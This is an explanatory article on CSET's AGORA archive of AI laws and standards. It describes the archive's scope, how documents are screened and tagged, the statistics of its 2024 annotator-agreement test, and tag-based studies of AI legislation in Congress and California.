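# AGORA: CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards

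## What AGORA is and which documents it holds

AGORA (AI GOvernance and Regulatory Archive) is a free collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about artificial intelligence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, publishes it through its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a platform for public data on new technologies. Most of the documents come from the United States, chiefly the federal government, but the collection also includes Chinese policy documents, company pledges and texts from multinational bodies. Anyone can search it online or download all of it as a dataset.

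Each entry in AGORA is a "document", which is either a whole law, rule or standard, or an AI-related part of a longer one. Alongside the text, ETO provides the issuing authority, the relevant dates, a plain-English summary and a set of tags. Annotators choose the tags from a fixed list of 77 concepts in five groups: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and application domains. Because all documents are tagged from the same list, researchers can count, for example, how many federal laws call for the evaluation of AI systems.

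### Origins and partners

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, which Arnold, Schiff and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference on AI ethics, describes two gaps the project was meant to fill. Analysts had no widely accepted set of concepts for describing AI rules, which made the rules hard to compare or aggregate. More basically, nobody had compiled the rules publicly and systematically. New texts were appearing almost daily from bodies with different powers and different definitions of AI. Developers could not easily learn which obligations applied to them, and legislators drafting bills could not easily see how others had handled the same problem.

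Trackers of AI policy existed before AGORA. Arnold and colleagues name those run by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, along with two registers of AI standards and several more specialised lists. They write that the compilers tended not to explain how they chose documents, where they looked or what their labels meant. Most of the lists lacked detailed labels and a downloadable format, and many showed signs of irregular upkeep. Arnold and colleagues criticise the group as a whole, without saying which tracker has which fault, in a paper presenting a competing resource. The criticism about upkeep, at least, does not apply today to the IAPP's *Global AI Legislation Tracker*, which had received a comprehensive update by February 2026. Its compilers also state that it does not cover every initiative. AGORA's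 screeners search the IAPP and OECD lists for candidate documents.

A beta version of AGORA went online in July 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) released the bulk dataset on 1 October and announced the tool's official launch in December; Price (2024), in *New Research Tool*, reposted the announcement on 11 December. New versions of the data appear on Zenodo, a public repository for research files. ETO's *AGORA Dataset* (2024) had reached version 1.6.0 by 5 November 2024, and ETO's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) was at version 1.30.0 on 16 June 2026. If the numbering has no gaps, that makes 24 releases in just over nineteen months.

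CSET has worked on AGORA from the start with the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue University, whose members were four of the founding paper's eleven authors. In 2026 CSET announced that two more teams would join: the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the EncyclopAIdia team at Carnegie Mellon University. The announcement is undated, but it comes before a newsletter issue dated 22 September 2026 on the Emerging Technology Observatory's blog. CSET continues to host the website and the underlying data. The three university teams help to find, screen and annotate documents and will publish their own analysis and tools, but the announcement does not specify which team does what.

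### The scope rule

A document belongs in AGORA if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. Screeners have to judge what counts as direct and substantive, and ETO gives them rules of thumb to limit their discretion.

"Substantively" refers to the operative text, the part of a document that has practical effect. A bill does not qualify if it mentions AI only in its "findings of Congress", where legislators explain why they are acting. A regulation does not qualify if it mentions AI only in the explanatory text published with it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Documents that mention AI only in passing are also excluded. A document need not use the words "artificial intelligence". Rules on machine learning, machine autonomy or algorithmic decision-making generally qualify, so the archive includes documents on autonomous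 vehicles and synthetic media.

The word "directly" affects the collection more, because it generally excludes laws that predate modern machine learning, even if they are highly relevant to AI. Arnold and colleagues give the example of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its ban on racial discrimination in employment can apply to an employer who uses software to sort job applicants, but AGORA leaves the Act out because it is a general law written long before such software existed. AGORA would include a federal regulation or guidance document that applies the Act to racially discriminatory AI.

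AGORA leaves out general law for practical reasons. Securities regulation, civil rights law, the common law of torts (the judge-made rules on liability for injury) and many other bodies of law have implications for AI. Arnold and colleagues call this set potentially unbounded, and point out that people could dispute the relevance of any given item in it. Leaving general law out keeps the collection manageable and gives it a boundary that users can understand. It also keeps the focus on what lawmakers have done in response to recent advances in AI, the subject Arnold and colleagues most want to study.

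Because of this choice, AGORA may not show all the law that governs a particular use of AI. A search for hiring software may turn up guidance on discrimination but not the statute that gives the guidance its force. If a regulator relies on old powers and has written nothing new about AI, the archive will hold nothing from it, however strictly it polices the use. Finding few documents on banking or medicine is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the dataset warns that analysing it alone cannot replace careful work on the rules for a given region, context and sector. AGORA also leaves out unwritten rules, and Arnold and colleagues caution that informal norms and practices can matter a good deal to how organisations use AI.

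### How documents get in

No single official source lists all AI law, so screeners collect candidate documents from many places. They search Congress.gov for federal legislation and the Federal Register for regulations, partly with saved queries. They also check other organisations' trackers and researchers' lists on narrower topics, such as Chinese AI regulation or the governance of the most advanced models.

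One person screens each candidate document to decide whether it is in scope, consulting colleagues in difficult cases. A second annotator reviews the whole document only at the tagging stage, so a law wrongly rejected during screening gets no second review. That matters to anyone who treats the archive as a sample. In 2024 Arnold and colleagues hoped to extend double review to screening if they found the capacity.

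Once a document is in AGORA, the screener finds its authoritative text and records its title, dates and status, which is "proposed", "enacted" or "defunct". Where feasible, the screener also splits the text into segments, often by section or subsection, so that annotators can tag each one separately.

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that authorises US defence spending, is very long and mostly unrelated to AI, but in recent years legislators have scattered AI provisions through it. The Emerging Technology Observatory calls such a text a "package". Screeners enter each distinct AI provision in a package as a separate document. The AGORA website has a collection of the NDAA's AI provisions for each fiscal year from 2021 to 2026.

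Splitting packages saves users from searching a whole defence budget for a paragraph on machine learning. It also means that one NDAA can yield many documents, while a free-standing AI statute usually yields one, however long it is. The number of documents in AGORA therefore differs from the number of laws, and military provisions take up more of the archive than the number of defence statutes would suggest.

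### What the archive holds so far

AGORA's scope rule isn't limited to one country, but the collection falls well short of everything the rule covers. ETO tries to collect U.S. federal material systematically, with a lag of no more than a few months. This material includes all executive orders and all enacted and proposed federal laws and regulations since 2020, along with other agency documents of major interest. ETO collects everything else ad hoc, including state laws, Chinese policy and corporate commitments, and describes those holdings as not necessarily comprehensive or representative. The federal collection may also have gaps, since *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a study that draws on the archive, reports that it holds most federal laws and regulations since 2020 and a majority of executive orders.

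In July 2024 AGORA had 168 fully annotated documents. Of these, 140 (83%) were US federal laws and regulations or sections of them, and the other 28 came from American states and localities, the Chinese central government and the European Commission. Screeners had accepted another 278 documents that annotators were still working on, and had identified 19 packages. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Know more about AI policy* reported that by the official launch that December, AGORA held hundreds of documents besides federal laws, from sources that included federal agencies, states and other countries, with a particular focus on China.

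The archive continued to grow. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a March paper on software that answers questions about AI policy, used a copy with 947 documents divided into 7,893 segments. The following month, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) put the total at over 1,000 documents. The Zenodo entry for the June version doesn't give a document count, but its compressed file was about 11% larger than the one in the Emerging Technology Observatory's January release, so the collection has probably kept growing.

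AGORA has somewhat more than doubled since July 2024, when screeners had accepted 446 documents, including those with unfinished entries. Counting from the earlier figure of 168 would overstate the growth as sixfold in under two years, because ETO published only finished records at that time. ETO now adds a document as soon as a screener accepts it, and annotators complete the entry later.

The best available description of the current mix is a rough one from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which describes the thousand or so documents as predominantly in English, of US origin and "government proposed", with the majority federal. If "proposed" means introduced but not enacted, the balance has shifted since 2024, when the annotators gave priority to adopted laws over pending ones. Collecting every AI bill in Congress would naturally have this effect, since few bills pass,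 and it would mean that a typical AGORA document may never have been legally binding. A user who needs exact proportions can calculate them from the dataset, which records the status of each document and the jurisdiction of each issuing authority.

### How much state activity lies outside

AGORA's weakness on state law is its most serious one for students of American policy, because most AI policymaking in the US happens in the states. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* likewise starts from the premise that most of this policymaking happens below the federal level.

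The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University counted 1,804 bills on AI and automated decision systems introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*). Of these, 240 were federal and 1,564, or 87%, came from the states and Washington, D.C., led by New York (176), Massachusetts (119) and California (112). AGORA, by contrast, holds more federal documents than state ones.

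Comparing the two collections gives a crude estimate of how many state bills AGORA is missing. If most of AGORA's roughly 1,000 documents are federal, at most about 500 come from all other sources. Even if all 500 were state bills from the same 28 months, AGORA would lack about two thirds of the 1,564. The missing share is almost certainly higher, because the 500 also include documents from China, companies and international bodies.

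That estimate needs care because the researchers at the ACLU and Brown counted something different from what AGORA's screeners look for. They selected bills by keyword, using terms such as "artificial intelligence", "deep fake" and "facial recognition", and then applied thresholds to remove bills that used the terms only in passing, such as an Arizona bill on pornography that mentioned facial recognition once. A human screener would probably reject some of the bills that remained. The researchers also left out bills from Puerto Rico, most of which are in Spanish, and about 89 budget bills, though AGORA would admit the AI provisions of a budget bill as parts of a package. Roughly 30% of the bills in the sample focus on setting up task forces, so the total is a poor measure of how many new duties states have tried to place on companies.

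Most importantly, few of these bills become law. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reports that 12% of AI-related bills from the 2025 state sessions passed. At that rate, the 1,564 bills would produce fewer than 200 laws, which a small team of annotators could handle. For a user who cares only about law in force, the gap is therefore much smaller than the raw count implies, but it still exists. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* found eight of the state's 18 AI laws from 2024 in the archive.

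ETO has since narrowed its plans for covering state law. In 2024, Arnold and colleagues wanted AGORA to eventually cover all state statutes within its scope, both enacted and proposed. ETO's stated priority is now to add state laws as they are enacted. It is improving coverage of past years one state at a time, through a series of blog posts that began with Utah. Each post on a single state links to all the AI-related laws that state has enacted since 2020.

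## How documents are tagged, and how reliable the tags are

A tag in AGORA records only whether a document addresses a concept. A statute devoted to biased hiring software gets the same bias tag as a long bill with one clause on the subject. Tag counts therefore depend on how the scheme defines each concept and how consistently annotators apply the definitions.

### The five groups of tags

A team with training in law, political science, data engineering and other fields drafted the scheme, with advice from potential users. Arnold and colleagues adapted three of the five groups of tags from existing lists and put together the other two themselves. Annotators work from a codebook that defines most of the tags in detail and gives sample text and keywords for the harder ones.

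Risk factors, such as bias, security and reliability, are properties of an AI system that make harm more or less likely. The team adapted them from the AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The bias tag covers "undesirable biases in the outputs of AI systems", including biases by race, gender or another commonly protected class. The codebook's sample text for this tag is a rule that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has undergone a bias audit in the past year.

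Harms are the bad consequences that a document is meant to prevent, such as injury, financial loss or damage to infrastructure. The harm tags come from categories that CSET researchers developed for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Harm to physical health or safety "includes death, injury, or a reduction in lifespan". The sample text for this tag requires clinical testing of a device that detects gastrointestinal lesions. The text mentions "adverse events" but not death or injury, so annotators have to infer the harm from the context.

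Risk factors and harms can be hard to tell apart. The scheme has a risk factor tag for safety and a harm tag for health or safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* describes the safety risk factor as a system's potential negative impact on human life, health, property or the environment. One of the examples is a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks, which a reader could just as easily classify as a harm.

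Governance strategies, the largest group of tags, describe how a document acts on AI, for example through evaluation, disclosure requirements or convening (bringing interested parties together). AGORA's leaders developed these tags during the first several months of annotation, adding to them as they read. The evaluation tag applies to "requiring, encouraging, etc." the systematic evaluation of AI systems, or of larger systems with AI built directly into them, so a law that only recommends testing gets the same tag as one that requires it.

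Most of the documents in that early period were US federal laws and regulations, so the strategies may suit American legislation better than other kinds of rules. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that their American affiliations shaped the scheme. In 2024 they were confident it would work for more varied documents, but they had not fully tested this.

A small group of tags covers incentives for compliance, the rewards and penalties common in AI statutes and regulations, such as subsidies and fines. One of these tags, access to business opportunities, applies when a document gives people who comply an advantage in obtaining business, or withholds one from people who don't. The advantage could be preferred access to public contracts, or the right to do business at all.

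Application domains are sectors such as healthcare, defence and transportation. The team adapted them from TINA, an industry taxonomy used in earlier studies of AI investment. Most are about as broad as the top-level sectors in the US government's industry classification, but government use of AI has its own subcategories because it attracts so much attention. Transportation includes autonomous vehicles, aerospace, AI-enabled drones and, less obviously, mobile robots for warehousing.

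The total of 77 tags dates from 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) still gave that number in its documentation in March 2026, and the documentation's log of major changes had no entry after the initial release in October 2024. This is good but indirect evidence that the number of tags hasn't changed. ETO's *AGORA codebook* is a separate document. ETO has stopped maintaining the web version, and its page now directs readers to a Google Docs file. Anyone who needs the exact number of tags for a given release can count the columns in the dataset, which has one true-or-false column per tag.

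*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* reports a much larger figure of 1,702 "unique tags", only ten of which appear more than 20 times. The researchers probably counted each distinct combination of tags as a separate tag. The average document had about ten tags in May 2024. At a similar rate, a typical tag would appear more than a hundred times across 947 documents.

### One provision from screening to publication

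Section 8411 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 is short enough to follow through the whole process. Its first subsection orders the Commandant of the Coast Guard to regularly assess unmanned maritime systems and satellite vessel tracking for possible use in Coast Guard missions. The second requires a report within a year, and every two years after that, on how these technologies have affected or could affect mission effectiveness.

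The section's order to carry out assessments doesn't mention artificial intelligence. A screener could still admit the section under AGORA's scope rule, because unmanned vessels involve machine autonomy. Because the section is part of a package, AGORA treats it as a separate document. The Emerging Technology Observatory's page for the record, *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Satellite Vessel Tracking Technologies*, has a notice identifying the longer law.

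The screener also saves a plain-text copy and divides it into segments. In the copy of AGORA used in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, documents averaged about eight segments and segments averaged 226 words. More than 99% of segments were under 1,000 words. Section 8411 is short and would yield one or two segments, with the obvious split between its subsections.

Next, a commercial language model drafts separate summaries of the whole document and each segment, using prompts written by staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO describes these drafts as generally reliable and useful, but its documentation gives no error rate. In the founding paper, annotators write the summaries themselves, so older records like Section 8411 may never have gone through this step. The model does not choose tags, although ETO may later use a language model to propose tags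 for segments.

An annotator then reviews the summaries and tags each segment. The annotator considers only operative text related to AI, and tags only what that text states or clearly and directly implies. A table of contents or an explanatory preamble gets no tags, even if it discusses AI at length.

The founding paper quotes the first subsection of Section 8411 as sample text for the transportation tag, and the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses the section to illustrate the tag for impact assessments, a type of evaluation. The second example fits only loosely, because ETO describes an impact assessment as a systematic prediction of a system's consequences before deployment, while the Coast Guard's report must also cover effects that have already occurred. An annotator might reasonably add the tag for government studies, since the section requires a recurring official report.

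The tags for a segment must also make sense without the rest of the document. Annotators disregard cross-references and any definitions given elsewhere of terms the segment uses. This causes little trouble in Section 8411, because the second subsection names the technologies again. If it had referred only to "the systems assessed under subsection (a)", an annotator would have had less reason to apply the transportation tag. However, annotators do consider definitions and cross-references when deciding whether a segment concerns AI, so a segment can count as AI-related and still have few tags.

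A second annotator, the "validator", reviews the full document and discusses any disagreements with the first. Annotators switch between the two roles from one document to the next, which reduces the chance that one person's habits will affect the whole archive. They refer disputes to AGORA's leaders and can search a log of earlier questions and answers.

CSET used a stricter procedure for the incident data that AGORA's harm tags derive from. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, two annotators classify every incident independently, before peer review and random quality checks. An AGORA validator reviews a colleague's completed work, and may be less likely to notice a missing tag than someone starting from a blank form.

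When the two annotators have resolved their disagreements, they mark the record complete. An automated script periodically updates the public dataset and website. A typical page, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XXXV, Section 3521* (2021), covers another maritime provision of the same act. It has a one-sentence summary, a link to the official source and a note that the provision applies primarily to the government.

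### Fields and filters in the dataset

Every release includes unfinished records, so the Emerging Technology Observatory marks the stage each record has reached. In the table of documents, "Annotated?" is true once the first annotator has finished, and "Validated?" is true once the validator has resolved any issues. The table of segments has equivalent fields, plus two that identify segments with no operative text or no connection to AI.

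These filters are important for calculating percentages. The language model doesn't assign tags, so a record that no annotator has read has none, and including such records in the total makes every tag look rarer than it is. Keeping only validated records avoids this problem but removes some of the newest documents, which may be the ones a researcher most wants to study.

Another field shows whether a record's summaries or tags include unreviewed machine output. It becomes false once a person has annotated the record, even if they kept most of the model's wording. Users can therefore filter out unchecked machine text, but they can't use this field to find summaries that people wrote from scratch. This matters little for most research, since ETO intends the summaries for skimming and gives annotators wide discretion over them.

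Most documents list their tags under "Segment-level tags", which combines the tags from all their segments. Annotators tagged the minority without segments as whole documents, under "Document-level tags". A researcher who reads only one field will miss part of the archive. When a document was tagged as a whole, it may also be unclear which passage justifies a tag.

The field "Primarily applies to the public sector" appears to have the wrong name. According to its description in the documentation, it is true when a document applies mainly to the private sector or civil society, and false when the document also applies to government. The description makes more sense than the name, because there is already a field called "Primarily applies to the government". Users can check this with a record such as Section 3521, which the website labels as applying mainly to the government. If the description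 is right, its "public sector" value should be false.

### The 2024 reliability test

Arnold and colleagues tested whether separate annotators would produce the same tags. They chose 21 documents of various types and jurisdictions, and gave each one to two annotator-validator pairs with no members in common. Each document therefore received two complete sets of 77 yes-or-no decisions. The test measures the consistency of the tags after review, not the consistency of individual annotators.

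Raw percentages of agreement can be misleading because most tags are absent from most documents. If a tag belongs on one document in 20, two people who never apply it will agree every time. Statisticians correct for this by estimating how much agreement would occur by chance, but they differ on the method, and the choice has a large effect on the results for rare tags.

Suppose that both pairs apply a tag to 1 of the 21 documents, neither applies it to 18, and each pair alone applies it to 1 more. They agree on 19 of 21, or 90%. Let p be this observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance. Three common measures, Cohen's kappa, Guilford's G and Gwet's AC1, can be written as (p − e) / (1 − e) and differ only in e. In the table, y₁ and y₂ are the shares of documents to which each pair applied the tag (here 2/21 for both), and y is their average.

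| Measure | Formula for e | e in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | y₁y₂ + (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) | .83 | .45 |
| Guilford's G | 1/2 | .50 | .81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2y(1 − y) | .17 | .88 |

With e fixed at one half, G simplifies to 2p − 1, or twice the agreement minus 1.

Kappa is low because two pairs that each say no to about 90% of documents would agree 83% of the time by chance. Only 17 percentage points remain for agreement above chance, and two disagreements remove more than half of them. G and AC1 avoid this penalty, so they are reasonable choices for a scheme with many rare tags, but they can also be too high. If one pair had applied the tag to two documents and the other had never applied it, agreement would still be 90%. Kappa would be zero, but G would remain .81 and AC1 would be about .90, even though the second pair had missed every case.

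Arnold and colleagues report a Guilford's g of 91.4, with tags ranging from 71.4 to 1, and a Gwet's AC1 of .83, with tags ranging from .43 to 1. They conclude that agreement varied but was generally substantial.

The two labels cannot both be right under the standard formulas. For yes-or-no decisions by two raters, the chance term in AC1 is never above one half, so AC1 can't be lower than G on the same data. Yet the reported AC1 is lower than the reported g, both overall and for the lowest tag. The figures fit together if the reported g is raw percentage agreement and the reported AC1 is G. For the lowest tag, agreement on 15 of 21 documents is 71.4%, and twice .714 minus 1 is .43. For the overall figures, twice .914 minus 1 is .83. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Arnold and colleagues have not described the figures this way. If it is correct, the actual overall AC1 was higher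 than .83.

Raw agreement of 91.4% would mean that the two pairs differed on six or seven of the 77 tags for an average document. That is a lot, since the median document in the archive had 8 tags in May 2024 and the average was 10.2. If the test documents were typical, both pairs would have applied the same seven or so tags to each document, about as many as they differed on. When one pair applied a tag, the other would have applied it about two thirds of the time. Most of the 91.4% would be tags that both pairs left off.

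Despite tagging errors, a count over hundreds of documents can be roughly right if annotators wrongly add a tag about as often as they wrongly omit it. Filtering by a tag will probably miss some documents on a subject, so a researcher who needs all of them should also search the full text.

### Limits of the test

Twenty-one documents are too few to estimate the reliability of any single tag precisely. With 15 agreements out of 21, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 50% to 86%. A perfect score may mean only that the tag never came up in the sample. Arnold and colleagues also give only the range of scores and don't name the weakest tags, so users don't know which to treat with most caution.

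In the 2024 test, pairs of annotators decided whether each tag applied anywhere in a document. Annotators now usually tag by segment, which could make the tags more or less reliable. A short passage is easier to read closely, but annotators lose context if they ignore definitions elsewhere in the document. Two annotators might also agree that a bill addresses bias but disagree about which section does so. The 2024 figures therefore may not apply to segment tags.

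The test also did not cover screening, which gets no second review. Arnold and colleagues do not report how often two screeners would make the same decision.

High agreement would not prove that the tags are correct, either. Both pairs used the same codebook, so any flaws in it could lead them to make the same mistakes. An outside panel of lawyers might read the same provisions differently.

The 2024 figures appear to be the only published ones for AGORA's own tags. CSET later worked with the MIT AI Risk Initiative to compare five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, but the comparison used other taxonomies, including MIT's list of AI risks. Repeating the original test would be useful now that annotators from MIT and Carnegie Mellon are due to join the project. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration* also outlines plans for new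 screening and annotation methods, intended to add documents faster and with more information about each.

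## What counts of the tags show about Congress and California

Arnold and colleagues wanted AGORA's tags to help answer questions such as which sectors AI rules commonly address and which risks and harms they neglect. In July 2025, Mina Narayanan and Sonali Subbu Rathinam applied these questions to the US Congress in a two-part study on the Emerging Technology Observatory's blog. They counted the tags on 147 documents, all from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025.

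AGORA is better suited to these counts for Congress than for any other legislature. In 2024, Arnold and colleagues wrote that the archive held all AI-relevant federal laws enacted from 2020 to 2023, so the study covers a nearly complete set of provisions. Its results depend much less on sampling error than on the choice of what to count and on what a tag can record.

### 147 documents from 24 laws

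Of the 147 documents, 111 come from the yearly defence acts, or NDAAs, and 36 from 19 other laws. Some of the 19 deal mainly with AI, while others focus on subjects such as energy conservation or airport operations and also mention AI. The NDAA for fiscal year 2023 had the most AI provisions, and the number did not rise steadily from year to year.

The Emerging Technology Observatory introduces the second part of the study as an analysis of "147 AI-related laws", but the 147 are documents drawn from only 24 laws. Five NDAAs became law in the period, those for fiscal years 2021 to 2025. The first took effect on 1 January 2021, when the Senate overrode a presidential veto, and the last in December 2024. The act for fiscal year 2020 falls outside the period because the president signed it in December 2019. Defence acts account for most of the documents but a minority of the laws.

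| | NDAAs | Other laws | NDAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| Documents | 111 | 36 | 76% |
| Documents per law | 22.2 | 1.9 | |

The count by document measures how many separate AI provisions Congress wrote, though it depends partly on how AGORA's screeners split legislative packages. The count by law measures how often Congress passed a statute that dealt with AI, so an NDAA with more than twenty AI provisions has the same weight as a law with one. The count by document is the better guide to where Congress puts its AI provisions, and it shows that they are overwhelmingly in the NDAA.

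Neither count shows how much of this legislation concerns defence, because legislators also use the NDAA to pass unrelated measures. Congress enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates AI research across civilian agencies, as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. The same NDAA contains the provision for the Coast Guard's survey of unmanned vessels.

Narayanan and Rathinam write that, "contrary to conventional wisdom", Congress has enacted many AI-related laws and provisions. Their claim is better supported for provisions, at about 28 a year, than for laws, at fewer than five a year.

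Military and public safety is the most common application domain tag, as expected given the number of NDAA provisions. It covers intelligence work and disaster response as well as weapons, and the two examples quoted by the Emerging Technology Observatory are fairly mundane. One requires a pilot programme "to optimize the logistics of aerial refueling and fuel management" with AI and other digital technology. The other requires the Director of National Intelligence to draft a possible policy on AI tools that people can use without writing code.

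Because three quarters of the documents come from NDAAs, the totals for every other tag mostly reflect NDAAs. A tag on half of the 147 documents could be on all 36 documents from other laws or on none of them. Narayanan and Rathinam do not report the two groups separately, so readers cannot tell from their figures how Congress treats AI outside the defence acts. Anyone with the dataset could find out by counting the tags on those 36 documents separately.

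### Studies and support, with few requirements

The five most common governance strategies are government studies, government support, evaluation, convening and "governance development", which means calling for further AI rules or guidance. Government support usually goes to education or research, such as scholarships in technical subjects the government considers critical. Most evaluations are impact assessments, like the Coast Guard's, or conformity assessments, which check whether a deployed system meets expectations set beforehand.

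Performance requirements, pilots and new institutions are less common. Narayanan and Rathinam group them as strategies that either place concrete demands on AI systems or commit the government to developing them further. They conclude that Congress is in the early days of governing AI and has mainly been laying the groundwork.

Tags for compliance incentives, such as fines and subsidies, appear so rarely that Narayanan and Rathinam left them out of their analysis. This rarity supports their view that Congress has demanded little of AI developers, since a law that binds companies usually sets a penalty for breaking it. It also partly reflects the fact that many of the provisions give orders to federal officials, whom Congress controls through budgets and hearings rather than fines.

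The quoted provisions show how little a single tag may mean. The example for the tag on government support for the AI workforce is section 513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, under which the Secretary of Defense "may carry out a program to make grants" for teaching certain subjects to high-school students in the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps. AI is the seventh of 13 entries in the list of subjects, between computational thinking and machine learning.

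Section 6504 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 requires the Director of the National Security Agency to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Security Center" within 90 days. The centre's functions include guidance on preventing attacks against AI systems. This order is much weightier than the optional school grants, but a tally of documents counts each once.

The second part of the study quotes nine provisions, and five of the quoted passages do not name AI or any AI technique. One is the Coast Guard provision on unmanned vessels. The other four concern the Pentagon's process for setting equipment requirements, grants for "smart city" transport projects, security products for mobile phones, and online deception aimed at military families. The passages are short extracts, and AI may well come up elsewhere in the same sections. But the study uses them to illustrate the tags, and they suggest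 that AI is a side issue in a fair number of the 147 documents.

### Potential and downsides

About twice as many documents address risk factors as address harms. Security is the most common risk factor, followed by reliability and safety, and more than half of the documents tagged for security deal with cybersecurity. The most common harms are to health or safety, rights or liberties, and infrastructure.

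Narayanan and Rathinam take the two-to-one ratio to suggest that Congress emphasises governing risks over addressing harms. Some of the gap probably comes from the tagging scheme. A bill can call for secure AI systems without saying how an insecure one might harm people. Annotators tag only what a text states or clearly implies, so such a bill would get a risk factor tag and possibly no harm tag, even if legislators wrote it to prevent that harm.

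Narayanan and Rathinam found that fewer documents mention risks or harms than propose strategies "such as government support, convening, or institution-building". They describe this as "possibly indicating" that Congress is more interested in harnessing AI's potential than in addressing its downsides.

This comparison is weak evidence, because almost every law takes some action that is likely to get a strategy tag. Even a law devoted to the dangers of AI would work through studies, evaluations or new offices. The AI Security Center provision, for example, creates an institution to reduce a risk, so it counts under both strategies and risk factors. A Congress preoccupied with risk would therefore still probably produce more documents with strategies than with risk factors.

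The most common strategies also do not clearly favour AI's potential over its risks. A government study can cover AI's dangers as easily as its uses, and Narayanan and Rathinam describe evaluations as a way to weigh benefits against risks. Of the five leading strategies, only government support plainly promotes AI, and some of that money goes to research on making AI safer. For instance, the Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act authorises testbeds for studying what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack.

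Some documents tagged for risks or harms have little to do with restraining American AI. One group of provisions tagged for safety seeks to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously where GPS is unavailable, which is at least as much about capability as safety. Documents tagged for harm to infrastructure include assessments of the threat from enemy drone swarms, and those tagged for violations of rights include a provision on investigating Chinese AI companies that support the detention camps in Xinjiang. The harm tags therefore cover both limits on American AI and defences against foreign AI.

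A fairer test would examine what each document with a risk or harm tag requires, of whom, and with what penalty. The tags can be used to find these documents, but someone would have to read the provisions. Comparing enacted laws with failed bills would also help, because an enacted law reflects what could get through both chambers and past the president, which may be much less than many members wanted.

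AGORA's documents from Congress can be used to compare the tags on enacted laws with those on bills that have not passed. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* reports that more than half of the archive's documents come from Congress, which means at least 474 of the 947 in the copy it used. The 147 enacted documents are less than a third of that number, and most of the rest are presumably bills that have not become law. If risk and harm tags were much more common among the bills, it would probably be because measures on the downsides of AI have trouble passing, not because legislators have no interest in them.

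The claim that Congress has imposed few specific requirements on AI is better supported, because it is based on how rarely particular strategies appear, without guessing at motives. It applies only up to March 2025. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave online platforms 48 hours to remove such images on request.

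### Eight laws from California

In late 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory published a similar but much smaller analysis of California. It covered the eight of the state's 18 AI laws from 2024 that annotators had tagged. Transparency was the most common risk factor, followed by safety and privacy. Disclosure was the most common governance strategy, followed by evaluation.

CSET's companion article, *California's Approach to AI Governance*, lists all 18 laws by topic. The list omits Senate Bill 1381, although the article's text names it as one of the eight tagged laws. That bill extended the state's law on child sexual abuse images to AI-generated material, as did Assembly Bill 1831, which is on the list. The archive therefore had tags for seven of the 18 listed laws, plus one that CSET apparently left out. The table shows how the seven were spread across CSET's topics.

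| Topic | Laws listed | Tagged in AGORA |
|---|---|---|
| Election content and sexually explicit material | 6 | 1 |
| Disclosure of AI use, training data and AI-generated content | 4 | 2 |
| Digital likeness and personal information | 3 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 2 | 2 |
| Education | 2 | 1 |
| Definition of AI | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 7 |

Nine of the 18 listed laws concern election content, explicit material, likeness or personal information. Annotators had tagged only one of those nine, compared with six of the others. The eight laws therefore don't represent the whole year well, because restrictions on fake or explicit content formed the year's largest group. Many of the missing laws would probably get harm tags, such as the one for violations of rights, but the analysis covers only risk factors and strategies.

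Even without this imbalance, eight laws would be too few to settle the ranking. If six of the eight had the disclosure tag, the number among all 19 laws, counting Senate Bill 1381, could be anywhere from six to 17, or 32% to 89%. A margin of error would not be valid, because it assumes a random sample and these were the laws that annotators had finished. Disclosure might well keep its lead, since CSET classes two of the untagged laws as disclosure laws. Privacy could move up, because one of the untagged laws, Assembly Bill 1008, extends the state's privacy protections to AI systems.

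The results accurately describe the eight laws, and ETO claims only that they offer "a small window" into the legislature's activity. Readers would learn more about California if ETO compared the results with a baseline. More than 100 documents in AGORA have both the transparency and disclosure tags, so the combination is not unique to the state.

ETO checked whether the emphasis on transparency continued by reading the text of Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, instead of counting tags. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have set penalties of up to 30% of a model's development cost. Senate Bill 53 instead requires developers to publish their safety protocols, and it caps the fines. Both bills provide for reporting dangerous incidents to the state, so both would probably get the disclosure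 tag. A tag for fines would not show the difference in their size, which was a large part of what changed between the two bills.

### Utah and the limits of strategy tags

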